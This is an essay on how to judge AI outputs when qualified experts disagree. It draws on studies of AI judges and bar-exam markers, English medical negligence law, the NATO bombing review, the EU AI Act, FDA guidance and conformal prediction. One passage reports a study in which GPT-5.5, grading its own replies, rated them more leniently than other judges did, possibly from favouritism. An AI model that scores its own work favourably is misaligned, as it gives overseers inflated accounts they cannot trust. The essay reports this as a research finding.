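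Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same task to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and compared it with 31 of the judges (the original paper counts 32). The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Posner and Saran had little or no success when they tried various prompts to make it decide more like the judges. They call GPT-4o a *formalist*, meaning a judge who decides cases using only the legal materials.

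Under the appeal courts' own test, the judges' response to sympathy looks like an error, because the judges gave weight to something irrelevant. But the experiment shows this only for the judges as a group. A judge who upheld the conviction of an unsympathetic defendant might have done the same for a sympathetic one, so nobody can say that a particular decision was wrong.

Their apparent indifference to precedent is harder to criticise. Spamann and Kloehn describe the precedent as weak, and a judge can often decline to follow a weak precedent for good reasons. The experiment also had only 31 judges, split into two groups. The difference between the groups has a standard error of up to 18 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

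Law students in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran point out that most people would not consider those students qualified to be judges, so following the law more closely may not make someone a better judge. In a 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The comparison is suggestive, but students lack many things besides a willingness to bend the law, such as experience with witnesses, so their formalism may not be what makes them unsuitable.

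Posner suggests that models learn the "official story" of law. Their training data includes the formal reasons judges give in published opinions, but not whatever else influenced their decisions. A model trained only on the formal reasons might well decide cases as if nothing else mattered.

AI judges' decisions also depend on their instructions. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored whether the result was just when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to do justice, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they were still far more rigid than people. Precedents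 had little effect on the models, unlike in *Judge AI*. The studies used different tasks, so GPT-4o's adherence to precedent in one appeal may not be a general trait.

### GPT-5 and the car accident

The second experiment directly tests the difference between rules and standards. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges a fictitious lawsuit over a car accident. The judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. The choice affected the money at stake because one state's law capped the damages.

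Half the design depended on whether the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming courts follow an old rule and apply the law of the place of injury. *What a Third Restatement of Conflict of Laws Can Do* explains that this rule is based on the idea that a claim arises where the last event needed to create it happened. South Dakota courts use a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. To identify that state, the judge weighs several connections, such as where the accident happened and where the parties live.

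The researchers varied which state was the scene of the accident and which was the parties' shared home, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. That made eight versions. Each judge had 50 minutes.

Judges reached the prescribed result about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and less than half the time under South Dakota's standard. Some seem to have avoided the cap on damages, and some favoured the old place-of-injury rule in either state. In the published paper, Klerman and Spamann call this "at best weak evidence" that the law matters or that rules constrain judges more than standards do. Sympathy had no detectable effect this time.

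*Silicon Formalism*, the follow-up to *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-5. The model reached the legally prescribed result in 100% of its decisions, while the judges did so in 52% of theirs. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in every condition, but some other models did not.

*Silicon Formalism* follows Klerman and Spamann in defining an error as a departure from the law. In practice, that means choosing a different state from the one the researchers think the law requires, so 52% is an accuracy score with the researchers' reading as the ground truth. The paper concedes that a departure may not be lawless. If the law is a standard, a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using the discretion the standard gives.

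The 52% can therefore mean two very different things.

On one reading, the judges were unreliable, because almost half got the answer wrong despite having a realistic file and nearly an hour. Posner mentions in his lecture that some made factual or legal errors. Wyoming's rule leaves little to weigh, so the 23% who departed from it can't easily be excused as using discretion. If a model can apply the rule every time, people whose money depends on the result have good reason to want its help.

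On the other reading, the judges were doing their job, because South Dakota law requires judges to weigh connections instead of counting them, and a judge could reasonably think the place of the accident mattered most. A judge might also have thought it unjust to cap a badly injured person's compensation because of where a car happened to be. On this view, GPT-5's perfect score shows only that it always gives the textbook answer to a question on which judges may differ.

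The two groups of judges fit these readings differently. If the 61 judges were divided evenly between the two states and both papers counted in the same way, about 29 departed from the prescribed result, roughly 7 under the rule and 22 under the standard. About three-quarters of the "errors" would then have occurred under the standard, where the paper concedes that a departure may be legitimate.

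But not every departure under the standard is an exercise of discretion. Suppose two judges in South Dakota both apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The first considers all the connections and decides that the accident's location matters most. The second applies the place-of-injury rule because she learned it at law school, and never asks which state has the closest relationship to the dispute. Others might dispute the first judge's choice, but the second judge has used the wrong legal test. Because their answers are identical, we could identify which departures were mistakes only from the judges' reasons. Careless guessing would produce about 50%, so a figure well below that suggests that many judges shared a different approach, which could be that of either judge in this example.

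Appeal courts would also be less forgiving than the second reading suggests. Federal appeal courts generally treat the choice of which state's law applies as a question of law and review it afresh, even if the test is a standard, so they could still reverse a trial judge who weighed the connections sensibly. A word like "reasonable" or "significant" in a legal test leaves room for judgement, but appeal courts don't always defer to the trial judge's.

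GPT-5's result under Wyoming's rule is the more straightforward success, because the rule has a clear answer and the model gave it every time. Klerman and Spamann's experiment has been online since a 2021 working paper, so the case may have been in GPT-5's training data, but current models can easily apply a clear rule to a short file anyway. GPT-5 was also very consistent under South Dakota's standard, but whether it showed good judgement depends on whether the textbook answer is the only defensible one.

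### Marking the Thai bar exam

A perfect score is impossible to interpret without knowing which other answers were defensible. A study from Thailand, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), provides that information for a small number of cases, because several qualified people judged the same answers and gave their reasons. Forty-two law students and legal practitioners took a mock bar exam with three essay questions on partnership and company law. Eight AI models also took it, without the examiners' knowledge.

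Three trained examiners and 26 AI models then separately marked the same 15 answers. All of them had the question, the official marking rules, a model answer and the candidate's essay. On the ten answers to two of the questions, the examiners agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75. Three leading models that the researchers studied more closely also had an alpha of 0.75.

The remaining question, on whether a company was bound by a deal its director had made, caused the trouble. Three candidates reached the right conclusion but didn't cite section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, the exception the model answer relied on. Under the marking rules, a correct conclusion gets 0 or 1 out of 10 if the reasoning is "unusable", and 7 or 8 if it is "good". The law covers the legal question, but the marking rules don't specify which of these scores applies when a candidate leaves out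 a decisive section.

| Candidate's answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Examiners' average | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Examiner A thought an answer without the decisive section had failed to justify its conclusion. Examiners B and C thought the candidate had shown the substance of the exception without naming it. Both views are coherent, and the marking rules don't exclude either. The pass mark in this mock exam was 15 out of 30, and the gap between examiners A and C on the first candidate was nearly half of that.

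Harsher marking by Examiner A doesn't fully explain the disagreement. On the other 12 answers, A averaged 5.5, compared with 6.3 for B and 6.1 for C. The markers disagreed about how much the missing section mattered, but none overlooked it. The three leading models all mentioned it in their comments on all three answers.

The researchers sorted the 26 models by the average mark they gave these three answers. Twenty-two averaged in or near the range that B and C used, three fell in the gap between the two readings, and only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came close to A. Even Nano gave the first answer 5.5, so no model consistently marked as A did. The 22 included models of every size and price from many companies. Models that had done badly in the exam were no more likely to mark like A than those that had done well.

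Of the 22 "in or near" the gap, 16 were inside the range of 6 to 8, four were below it and two above, by the averages that Akarajaradwong and colleagues report. On the first answer, the three leading models gave 5.5 or 6, the marks for "acceptable" reasoning, which none of the three examiners had chosen. Some models' averages also hide odd marking. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave all 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, so its average fell in the gap because it mixed high and low marks, not because it took a moderate view of the omission. The clearest finding is that A's reading almost disappeared among the models. It is less clear that they adopted B and C's.

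Developers usually choose the AI judge whose marks are closest to the examiners' average. That would make this worse, because they would reject any model that marks like A. The average for the first answer is 5.3, so a developer would favour a model that gives it about 5.5, although no examiner thought it deserved a middling mark.

These results come from three answers to one question and one dissenting examiner. Other examiners might have split differently, or the Bar Council might say that A's reading was never acceptable. The models are also at least a generation behind the current ones. The study is most useful for showing that models can agree very closely with one another on the same cases that divide experts. Over all 15 answers, alpha was 0.77 for the three leading models and 0.36 for the examiners. That gap came almost entirely from one question that the marking rules had left open,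 so the figures alone don't show that the models were better markers.

### When one system decides every case

The models' decisions in these studies were more uniform than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases, and the models' sentences varied significantly less. Katz and Zamir also found much less variation among the models' decisions than among people's. But GPT-5.4 Pro changed some of its marks when the Thai researchers asked it to mark the same answers three more times.

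Uniformity is valuable in itself. Kieffaber (2025), in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, argues that a machine judge would be more predictable than any present legal regime. Two people with identical cases would get the same result, and both could plan around it. The four-year gap between the sentences given by a typical pair of judges is a reason to take this argument seriously.

But uniformity doesn't make a contestable choice correct. Suppose 900 candidates leave out the decisive section, and the three Thai examiners each mark 300 of them. A fails 300 and the others pass 600. If one lenient model marks everyone instead, all 900 pass. The number of wrong results depends on which reading is right:

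| | If the strict reading is right | If the lenient reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| Three examiners | 600 wrong | 300 wrong |
| One lenient model | 900 wrong | 0 wrong |

If each reading is equally likely to be right, both methods produce 450 wrong results on average. The model does better only if the lenient reading is more likely to be right. Whatever the odds, the examiners' mistakes are spread out, while the model makes either no mistakes or 900. If both readings are defensible, neither method produces errors, but the model has the advantage of treating all candidates alike.

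A repeated choice also affects the same people each time. If one loan officer refuses an applicant with a short credit history, the applicant might persuade another officer or another bank. But if every bank uses the same model, the applicant can't borrow anywhere, and a reviewer who looks at only one refusal won't see the problem, because each refusal may be a defensible judgement call.

Disagreement between judges also helps courts notice questions that need an answer. The US Supreme Court often takes a case because appeal courts in different parts of the country have decided the same point differently. If one system had decided the point the same way everywhere, the losing side could still appeal, but no conflict would draw attention to the question.

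Consulting several models helps only if they differ. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, argues that choosing a model for legal work is, at scale, a choice among competing philosophies of contract. He recommends that lawyers disclose which models and prompts they use and check important advice on more than one system. He also suggests that the parties could name a "model of record" in advance. Checking more than one system would expose disagreements between models, but in the Thai exam, a candidate's lawyer could have consulted 25 of the 26 models without learning that a qualified examiner would give the answer 1 out of 10.

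*Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) argues that when we are unsure what a judge ought to do, it is a mistake to pick the most plausible answer and have a machine apply it. This *normative uncertainty*, as Cox calls it, can remain even when we know all the facts. One of her objections is that picking an answer in advance ignores the stakes. Suppose a judge is 60% sure that the law should let a landlord evict a tenant who pays a day late. If wrongly evicting someone is ten times as bad as wrongly letting them stay, the expected harm is 0.4 × 10 = 4 from evicting and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from not evicting. The judge should let the tenant stay, but a machine built to apply the more plausible view would evict.

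Her other objection is that a fixed choice of theory can miss improvements that involve no trade-off. If two sentences are equally good under the chosen theory of punishment, but one is clearly better under a rival theory that might be true, it makes sense to choose that one. A machine that uses only the first theory has no basis for doing so. A developer could answer both objections by building a machine that weighs several theories, but would then have to decide how much weight each should get.

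In the lecture that the University of Chicago Law School reported, Posner said of evenly balanced cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." People could argue about a machine's choice too, provided they knew it had made one. But the choice may stay hidden, because a system that interprets a standard the same way every time has in effect turned it into a rule. If a model finds every driver above 78 miles per hour unreasonable, the road has a speed limit of 78 that no legislature has debated and no sign displays. The Thai Bar Council could settle the question in its own case by adding a sentence to the marking rules that says how many marks to deduct for an omitted section. A mark that contradicted that sentence would then be an error, whether an examiner or a model gave it.

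## What do professional standards and AI rules accept as correct?

Doctors and military commanders often face choices that no written rule settles, and lawyers have developed tests for which of those choices count as wrong. These tests can be adapted for AI systems. Regulators' rules for AI contain much less guidance on questions where experts disagree.

### What a responsible body of doctors would accept

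The English test for medical negligence comes from a case about electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the brain to cause a seizure. A patient, John Bolam, suffered fractures during the treatment. His doctor had neither given him a muscle relaxant nor had staff restrain him, and doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*, an article from MDDUS, which defends doctors against claims, explains that people generally believed restraint could sometimes make a fracture more likely.

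In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if "a responsible body of medical men" accepts the practice as proper. This rule, known as the *Bolam test*, doesn't require most doctors to accept the practice. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted that 11 spinal surgeons, out of more than 1,000 orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons, could be a responsible body.

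A judge also cannot pick between two competent groups by deciding which is more persuasive. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, two consultants thought a patient probably had tuberculosis, but they operated before her test results came back to check for cancer. The operation damaged a nerve that controls the voice, and she turned out to have tuberculosis. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that showing that competent doctors thought the operation a mistake did not prove negligence if equally competent doctors supported it. Later events showing that the operation was unnecessary did not prove negligence either.

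If eight of ten surgeons would operate and two would wait, a program scored on accuracy against the majority label loses a point for recommending waiting. Under the Bolam test, waiting could still be acceptable, depending on who the two surgeons are and what reasons they have.

The reasons matter because of a later case, *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy was in hospital with croup when he twice turned pale and struggled to breathe. A nurse called the doctor, who never came, and the boy later stopped breathing and suffered severe brain damage. The hospital admitted that the doctor should have come, but argued that she would not have put a tube down his windpipe if she had, and that a competent doctor could have made the same choice. A tube would have saved him, but inserting one is risky and distressing for a small child, and he had seemed well between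 the attacks.

According to Timms' *Clinical Negligence*, a law firm summary, the House of Lords accepted the hospital's expert evidence as logical, and the family lost. But the court also limited the Bolam test. A doctor with expert support can still be liable if the judge is not satisfied that the experts' opinion is "reasonable or responsible", according to the judgment quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) describes this as a power to reject, in a rare case, an opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis.

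### What a reasonable commander would accept

The law of war covers both plain mistakes and judgement calls, which often occur in the same campaign. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia.

On 7 May 1999, NATO aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. They meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. An American intelligence officer had its street address, but none of the available maps showed the building. The officer estimated its position with a technique that gives only approximate locations, and mistakenly chose the embassy. Reviewers then checked the target against databases that did not have the embassy's correct location. This was a categorical error, because anyone who knew the street could have corrected it.

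Two weeks earlier, NATO had deliberately bombed what it knew was the Serbian state television building, killing between 10 and 17 people. One question was whether the attack was proportionate. The law prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Broadcasting apparently resumed within hours, which suggests that the advantage was small. NATO argued that the station was one part of a large communications network that no single strike could disable.

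Lives and military advantage can't be measured in a common unit, so the committee proposed using the values of a "reasonable military commander". Some cases are easy under this test. A commander can't justify bombing a refugee camp by saying that people there knit socks for soldiers, but can bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing a field nearby. Between these extremes, the committee expected a human rights lawyer and a combat commander to weigh the same facts differently, and commanders with different training and experience to disagree with each other. It concluded that the number of deaths at the television station was high but not clearly disproportionate.

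The legality of the strike also depended on the reason for it. The committee considered it acceptable insofar as NATO was trying to disrupt military communications. If NATO's only aim had been to silence propaganda, some experts might well have questioned whether the station was a lawful target, even though the building, the bomb and the deaths would have been the same.

### A criterion for AI outputs

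These tests suggest a criterion for AI. When a question is a judgement call, an output is acceptable if it meets two conditions:

- It is inside the *defensible range*, which contains the answers that a responsible group of informed practitioners would accept for reasons that withstand scrutiny.
- The system reached it on relevant grounds, without relying on a false fact or an irrelevant feature.

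Appeal courts check much the same things when they review a trial judge's discretionary decisions. The range also resembles the valid response set that Guerdan and colleagues proposed for labelling, but someone has to examine the reasons for each answer as well as collect the answers.

The second condition is harder to check for a program than for a person. A doctor can explain her reasons under cross-examination, though she may not know or admit what influenced her. A language model can also explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe what produced that answer. A more reliable check is to change one irrelevant detail and see whether the output changes, as researchers did when they made a defendant more or less sympathetic. If a lending program approves an application and then refuses the same application under a different name, its grounds are suspect even if both answers are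 within the range.

The criterion does not replace a factual check. The Bolam test could protect a radiologist who misses a tumour after reading the X-ray as carefully as any colleague would have, but her label is still wrong. If a developer scored a program only by whether some radiologist would have agreed with it, the score would measure whether the program's mistakes were excusable.

### Testing the criterion on one patient

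The *McCulloch* case shows how this works. Neil McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital in 2012 with severe chest pain and fluid around his heart. A cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, visited him during a second stay. He told her he had no chest pain. It was not clear that he had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. She did not prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, or discuss one with him. Four days later he died when the fluid stopped his heart from filling.

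His family sued. One expert witness, Dr Flapan, said that doctors usually prescribe these drugs for pericarditis even without pain, because reducing the inflammation reduces the fluid. Another, Dr Bloomfield, saw no benefit in them for a patient without pain, and this patient had a history of stomach trouble that the drugs could make worse. A third, Dr Weir, accepted that practice could vary in such a case.

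The trial judge found logical support for both views. Clinical experience supported Flapan's view, since patients who take the drugs usually improve. Bloomfield's view also had support, because patients often improve without them and no clinical trial had shown that the drugs change how the fluid progresses. The UK Supreme Court agreed that Labinjoh had not been negligent.

Suppose an AI system had advised on this patient. Here are four outputs it might have produced:

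| Recommendation and reason | Inside the range? | Relevant grounds? |
|---|---|---|
| No anti-inflammatory, because he has no pain and the diagnosis is uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| An anti-inflammatory, with a second drug to protect his stomach, to reduce the fluid | Yes | Yes |
| No anti-inflammatory, because another patient's notes mention an allergy | Yes | No |
| An anti-inflammatory at ten times the maximum dose, to reduce the fluid | No | Yes |

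The first two recommendations are opposites, and both are acceptable. The third is the same as the first, but it results from a mix-up that could harm the next patient. A developer who scored the system against a majority label would give the first and third outputs the same score. Also, if the three witnesses had each had to pick one answer, Weir's choice would have decided the majority label, even though Weir accepted that practice could vary.

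McCulloch's death does not show which of the first two recommendations was better, because nobody knows whether the drug would have saved him. If a good clinical trial showed that anti-inflammatories prevent dangerous build-ups of fluid in patients without pain, withholding them might stop being defensible, and an evaluation that relied on the old range of defensible recommendations would need updating.

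The court also considered which treatments a doctor must tell a patient about. In its example, a condition has ten possible treatments, each of which some responsible body of doctors would consider. If a doctor judges only four of them reasonable, and a responsible body of doctors supports that view, she must describe all four but need not mention the other six. An AI system that named only the best of the four could therefore give a defensible recommendation and still omit options that the patient should hear about.

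### What the criterion costs

The most obvious problem with evaluating AI against accepted professional practice is that a profession's bad habits count as correct. Doctors now routinely give patients an anaesthetic and a muscle relaxant before electroconvulsive therapy. In 1957 a responsible body of doctors thought it acceptable to omit the relaxant, so an AI system that recommended omitting it would have passed the evaluation, even though patients were breaking bones.

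Courts rarely reject accepted professional practice, even when they have the power to, but the Court of Appeal did so in *Hucks v Cole* (1968). A doctor knew that a new mother had an infection that could lead to a dangerous fever, but he did not give her penicillin. Several distinguished doctors testified that they would have done the same. The court still found the doctor negligent, because penicillin would have removed a grave risk easily and cheaply. One of the judges wrote of a "lacuna in professional practice", a phrase that Timms also quotes. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent would be a reviewer who can reject an answer that the whole panel accepts. That reviewer would need evidence from outside the panel.

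The range of acceptable answers also depends on which profession judges them, just as it depends on who is on the panel in a medical exam. A panel of military commanders may accept more civilian deaths than an equally careful panel of human rights lawyers would.

Professional opinion isn't the right test for every question. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks, even if other doctors wouldn't, because patients are entitled to decide which risks to run. The McCulloch family's lawyers argued that patients should also hear about every reasonable treatment, with a court deciding what counts as reasonable. The judges rejected this because patients would get too much information, and doctors would list every conceivable option to protect themselves from being judged in hindsight. These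 worries are sensible, but the ruling means that the treatments a patient hears about can depend on which doctor she sees.

Like the valid response set, the criterion examines one output at a time, so it can miss unfairness. If a lender's program approved every man with a borderline application and refused every woman with one, each decision would be within the range. Only a comparison across files would reveal that the decisions depended on an irrelevant feature, the applicant's sex.

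Finally, both legal tests are designed to decide whether someone is to blame. The committee on the NATO bombing was advising whether to open criminal investigations, so "not clearly disproportionate" is a much weaker finding than "right". A hospital choosing between two AI systems would want to know more than that neither is negligent. The criterion is most useful for identifying outputs to reject, and a developer needs another way to rank the rest.

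### Accuracy and oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates a list of *high-risk* uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, marking students' work and helping judges apply the law. Experts in all three areas often disagree. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider, usually the developer, must state in the instructions the system's accuracy level and the measure used. The article also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy. It does not specify what the system's output should match, how many people should supply the labels, or what to do if they disagree.

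One provider could therefore test a lending program against a single loan officer's past decisions and report 90% accuracy. Another could test its program against a panel of ten and report 80%. A bank comparing the two figures would learn very little unless the providers also explained whose decisions they had counted as correct.

Article 10, on data, requires datasets to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors". This is reasonable for labels that record facts, such as an applicant's income. But if the labels record opinions, a provider might comply by deleting answers that differ from the majority's as mistakes, which would remove the evidence that people disagreed.

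Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system

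These powers are very useful against categorical errors, such as a misread income. But on a judgement call, overriding the system replaces one defensible answer with another. If the strict Thai examiner had overseen the lenient models, she might have failed hundreds of candidates whom her two colleagues would have passed, and her overrides would have been recorded as corrections.

The Act comes closest to a rule about disagreement in its provisions on *remote biometric identification*, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If one of them isn't convinced, nobody may act. But this rule covers disagreement about a question of fact, whether two photographs show the same person. Neither Article 14 nor Article 15 addresses cases where qualified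 people agree on the facts and still reach different conclusions.

Neither article binds providers of high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed the duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The people writing technical standards could use the delay to define accuracy for contested questions.

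### What the FDA expects of expert panels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone into more detail about where the ground truth comes from. Its nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025 describes what companies should submit when they want to sell a medical device that uses AI. The guidance defines a reference standard as the "best available representative truth" about each patient's condition.

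If clinicians' opinions form the reference standard, the company should report how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, what information they saw, and how their answers were combined into a single result. It should describe the uncertainty in the standard and how it plans to handle unclear or missing results. It should also measure how much clinicians differ from one another, or from their own earlier readings, and assess whether that variation is normal for the task. The FDA recommends that people labelling data do so without seeing one another's answers.

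The FDA therefore treats expert disagreement mainly as a source of uncertainty about a patient's true condition. That suits a program that looks for tumours better than one that recommends treatments, because two doctors can agree completely about McCulloch's condition and still disagree about ibuprofen. The list doesn't specify a minimum number of clinicians or an acceptable level of agreement, or say whether a device should get credit for an answer that only a minority supports. But a company that follows the list would at least give reviewers enough information to notice the problem.

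The guidance also helps in checking a system's grounds. The FDA warns that a program can learn from something irrelevant, such as the ruler that doctors often place beside a suspicious mole before photographing it. If the cancerous moles in both the training and test images have rulers next to them and the harmless ones don't, the program can score well by detecting rulers. Every answer could match the reference standard, and the program would still fail the second condition of the criterion.

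### Two clinicians, two safety rates

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) shows how much can depend on the choice of judge. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had four AI models reply. A reply counted as appropriate if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. A confident answer that ignored the gap counted as unsafe.

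Two independent clinicians, whom the paper calls O and G, judged 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. O considered 52% appropriate, and G 70%. They agreed on 37 of the 50, and their kappa was 0.47. Four AI judges rated the same replies:

| Judge | Appropriate | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician O | 52% | 48% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 34% |
| Clinician G | 70% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 28% |
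| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 16% |

The same replies are therefore three times as dangerous by O's ratings as by GPT-5.5's. All four AI judges were clearly more lenient than O, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than G. Someone who hired only O would conclude that AI judges can't be trusted with safety, but might have been fairly satisfied with three of them after hiring only G instead.

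GPT-5.5 was also one of the four models under test. It rated 14% of its own replies to the 50 conversations unsafe, the second-best result. The other three judges rated 30% of those replies unsafe on average, which put GPT-5.5 third. Part of the gap arises because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge of every model's replies, but favouritism or familiarity with its own style could also contribute. Newer versions have replaced these models, but a developer who uses a model to grade its own replies still runs the same risk.

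Afrasyab suggests the clinicians may have been following different policies. One clinician might want a chatbot to ask for missing details before it gives any advice, while another might accept provisional safety advice as long as the reply makes clear what information is missing. In one conversation, a user's question about whether a single line of cocaine was safe broke off in the middle of a word. Gemini noted the break, guessed the rest and firmly answered no. GPT-5.5 rated that reply unsafe, but a clinician could reasonably prefer it to a request for clarification.

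The published percentages are enough to work out how the clinicians' answers overlapped:

| | G accepts | G rejects |
|---|---|---|
| O accepts | 24 | 2 |
| O rejects | 11 | 13 |

G accepted 11 replies that O rejected, while O accepted only two that G rejected. If the clinicians had been careless, we would expect those numbers to be similar. The gap fits a difference in policy or strictness much better than random slips. But the paper doesn't report the clinicians' reasons, so we can't tell whether either policy was behind a particular answer.

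Some of the deletions were also poor tests. The 50 replies came from 33 shortened conversations, and Afrasyab, a doctor, found that 14 of these could still be answered properly and 7 were writing or administrative tasks. On the 28 replies to clinical questions that lacked necessary information, O accepted 46% and G 68%. The gap was at least as large, so the flawed questions don't explain it. The figures are rough, though, because there were only two clinicians and few replies.

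Afrasyab also rated the replies, but a third opinion didn't settle the matter. Afrasyab agreed with O on 47 of the 50, so the majority accepted 54%, close to O's figure. If the third rater had shared G's approach, the majority would have accepted close to 70%. The FDA's list would have required a company to report this disagreement, and Article 15 would have required it to declare an accuracy level, but neither would have specified which policy to use.

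Under the criterion, a developer could report three numbers instead of one: 24 replies that both clinicians accepted, 13 that both rejected, and 13 on which they split. The replies that both rejected are most likely to be errors and should be fixed first. The split replies are within the defensible range only if both clinicians' policies are sound, which someone else would have to assess. A hospital could then choose a policy and write it into the chatbot's instructions. If it required the chatbot to ask before advising, and O had applied that rule correctly, the 11 replies that only G accepted would count as mistakes.

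## What should a system do when no answer is clearly correct?

Suppose a doctor asks an AI system whether to give an anti-inflammatory to a patient like Neil McCulloch, and both yes and no are in the defensible range. The system could respond in four ways:

| Response | Example | Who decides | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and give reasons | "No, because he has no pain and the diagnosis is uncertain" | The system, unless the doctor objects | The doctor doesn't learn that the other answer was defensible |
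| Return a set of answers | "Either is reasonable, for these reasons" | The doctor | The list is too long to help, or includes a bad option |
| Abstain | "I can't advise on this" | Nobody yet | The patient waits |
| Pass the case to a person | The system sends the file to a cardiologist | The cardiologist | The cardiologist is busy, or no better placed to judge |

### Choosing and giving reasons

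Sometimes a system has to choose because there is no time to present the options. A self-driving car overtaking a cyclist, for example, has to pick one of several reasonable passing distances itself.

If the doctor has time to read the system's reasons, they help her catch a false fact, such as an allergy that belongs to another patient. The reasons are more useful if they also mention the main alternative. "Some cardiologists would prescribe it to reduce the fluid" adds just one sentence, and a doctor who disagrees can see from it that she hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

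Giving a reason can also make a near-tie look like a real difference. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton takes an example from David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, in which an algorithm scores one kidney patient at 9.542 and another at 9.541. "She had the higher score" would be a true explanation for giving the first patient the kidney, but a poor justification. The firm suggests treating the two as effectively equal and choosing between them by some other method.

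People can also settle the trade-off before any case arises. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of how far donated livers should travel in the United States. Sending them further gives the sickest patients a fairer chance, but the organs spend longer in transit. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies and identified those that were worse than another policy in some respect and better in none. They left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers have chosen, a system can rank patients without asking anyone, and it can cite as its reason a policy that the public can read and criticise.

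### What a set of answers guarantees

*Conformal prediction* is a way of building sets of answers that contain the correct one a chosen proportion of the time. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) gives the standard procedure:

1. Collect *n* labelled items that the program has not seen. For each one, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the correct label.
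2. Choose α, the share of misses you will tolerate. Arrange the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the cut-off.
3. For a new item, calculate the same score for every possible label, and return all the labels that score no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 photographs of skin growths and α = 10%, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.70, the set for a new photograph includes every condition to which the program gives a probability of at least 30%. If the program gives haemangioma 45%, melanoma 35% and an ordinary mole 20%, the set contains haemangioma and melanoma.

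The set will contain the correct label at least 90% of the time if the new photographs are like the old ones. The 90% is an average over all photographs, so a program could reach it by including the correct label for all of the easiest 80% and only half of the hardest 20%.

The guarantee also assumes that each item has one correct label. Suppose 60% of dermatologists would call every growth in a collection harmless and 40% would call it suspicious, while the program always assigns "harmless" a probability of 95%. If the developer uses majority labels, every score is 0.05 and the program returns only "harmless". The set always contains the majority label, but it omits the answer 40% of dermatologists would give. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) reports such lopsided probabilities from the language model Qwen3-14B, which put nearly all its probability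 on one answer when predicting review scores.

In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023), Stutz and colleagues propose drawing several labels for each item at random from the experts' opinions. In the example, about 40% of the scores would then be 0.95, which would raise the cut-off to 0.95, so the program would return both answers.

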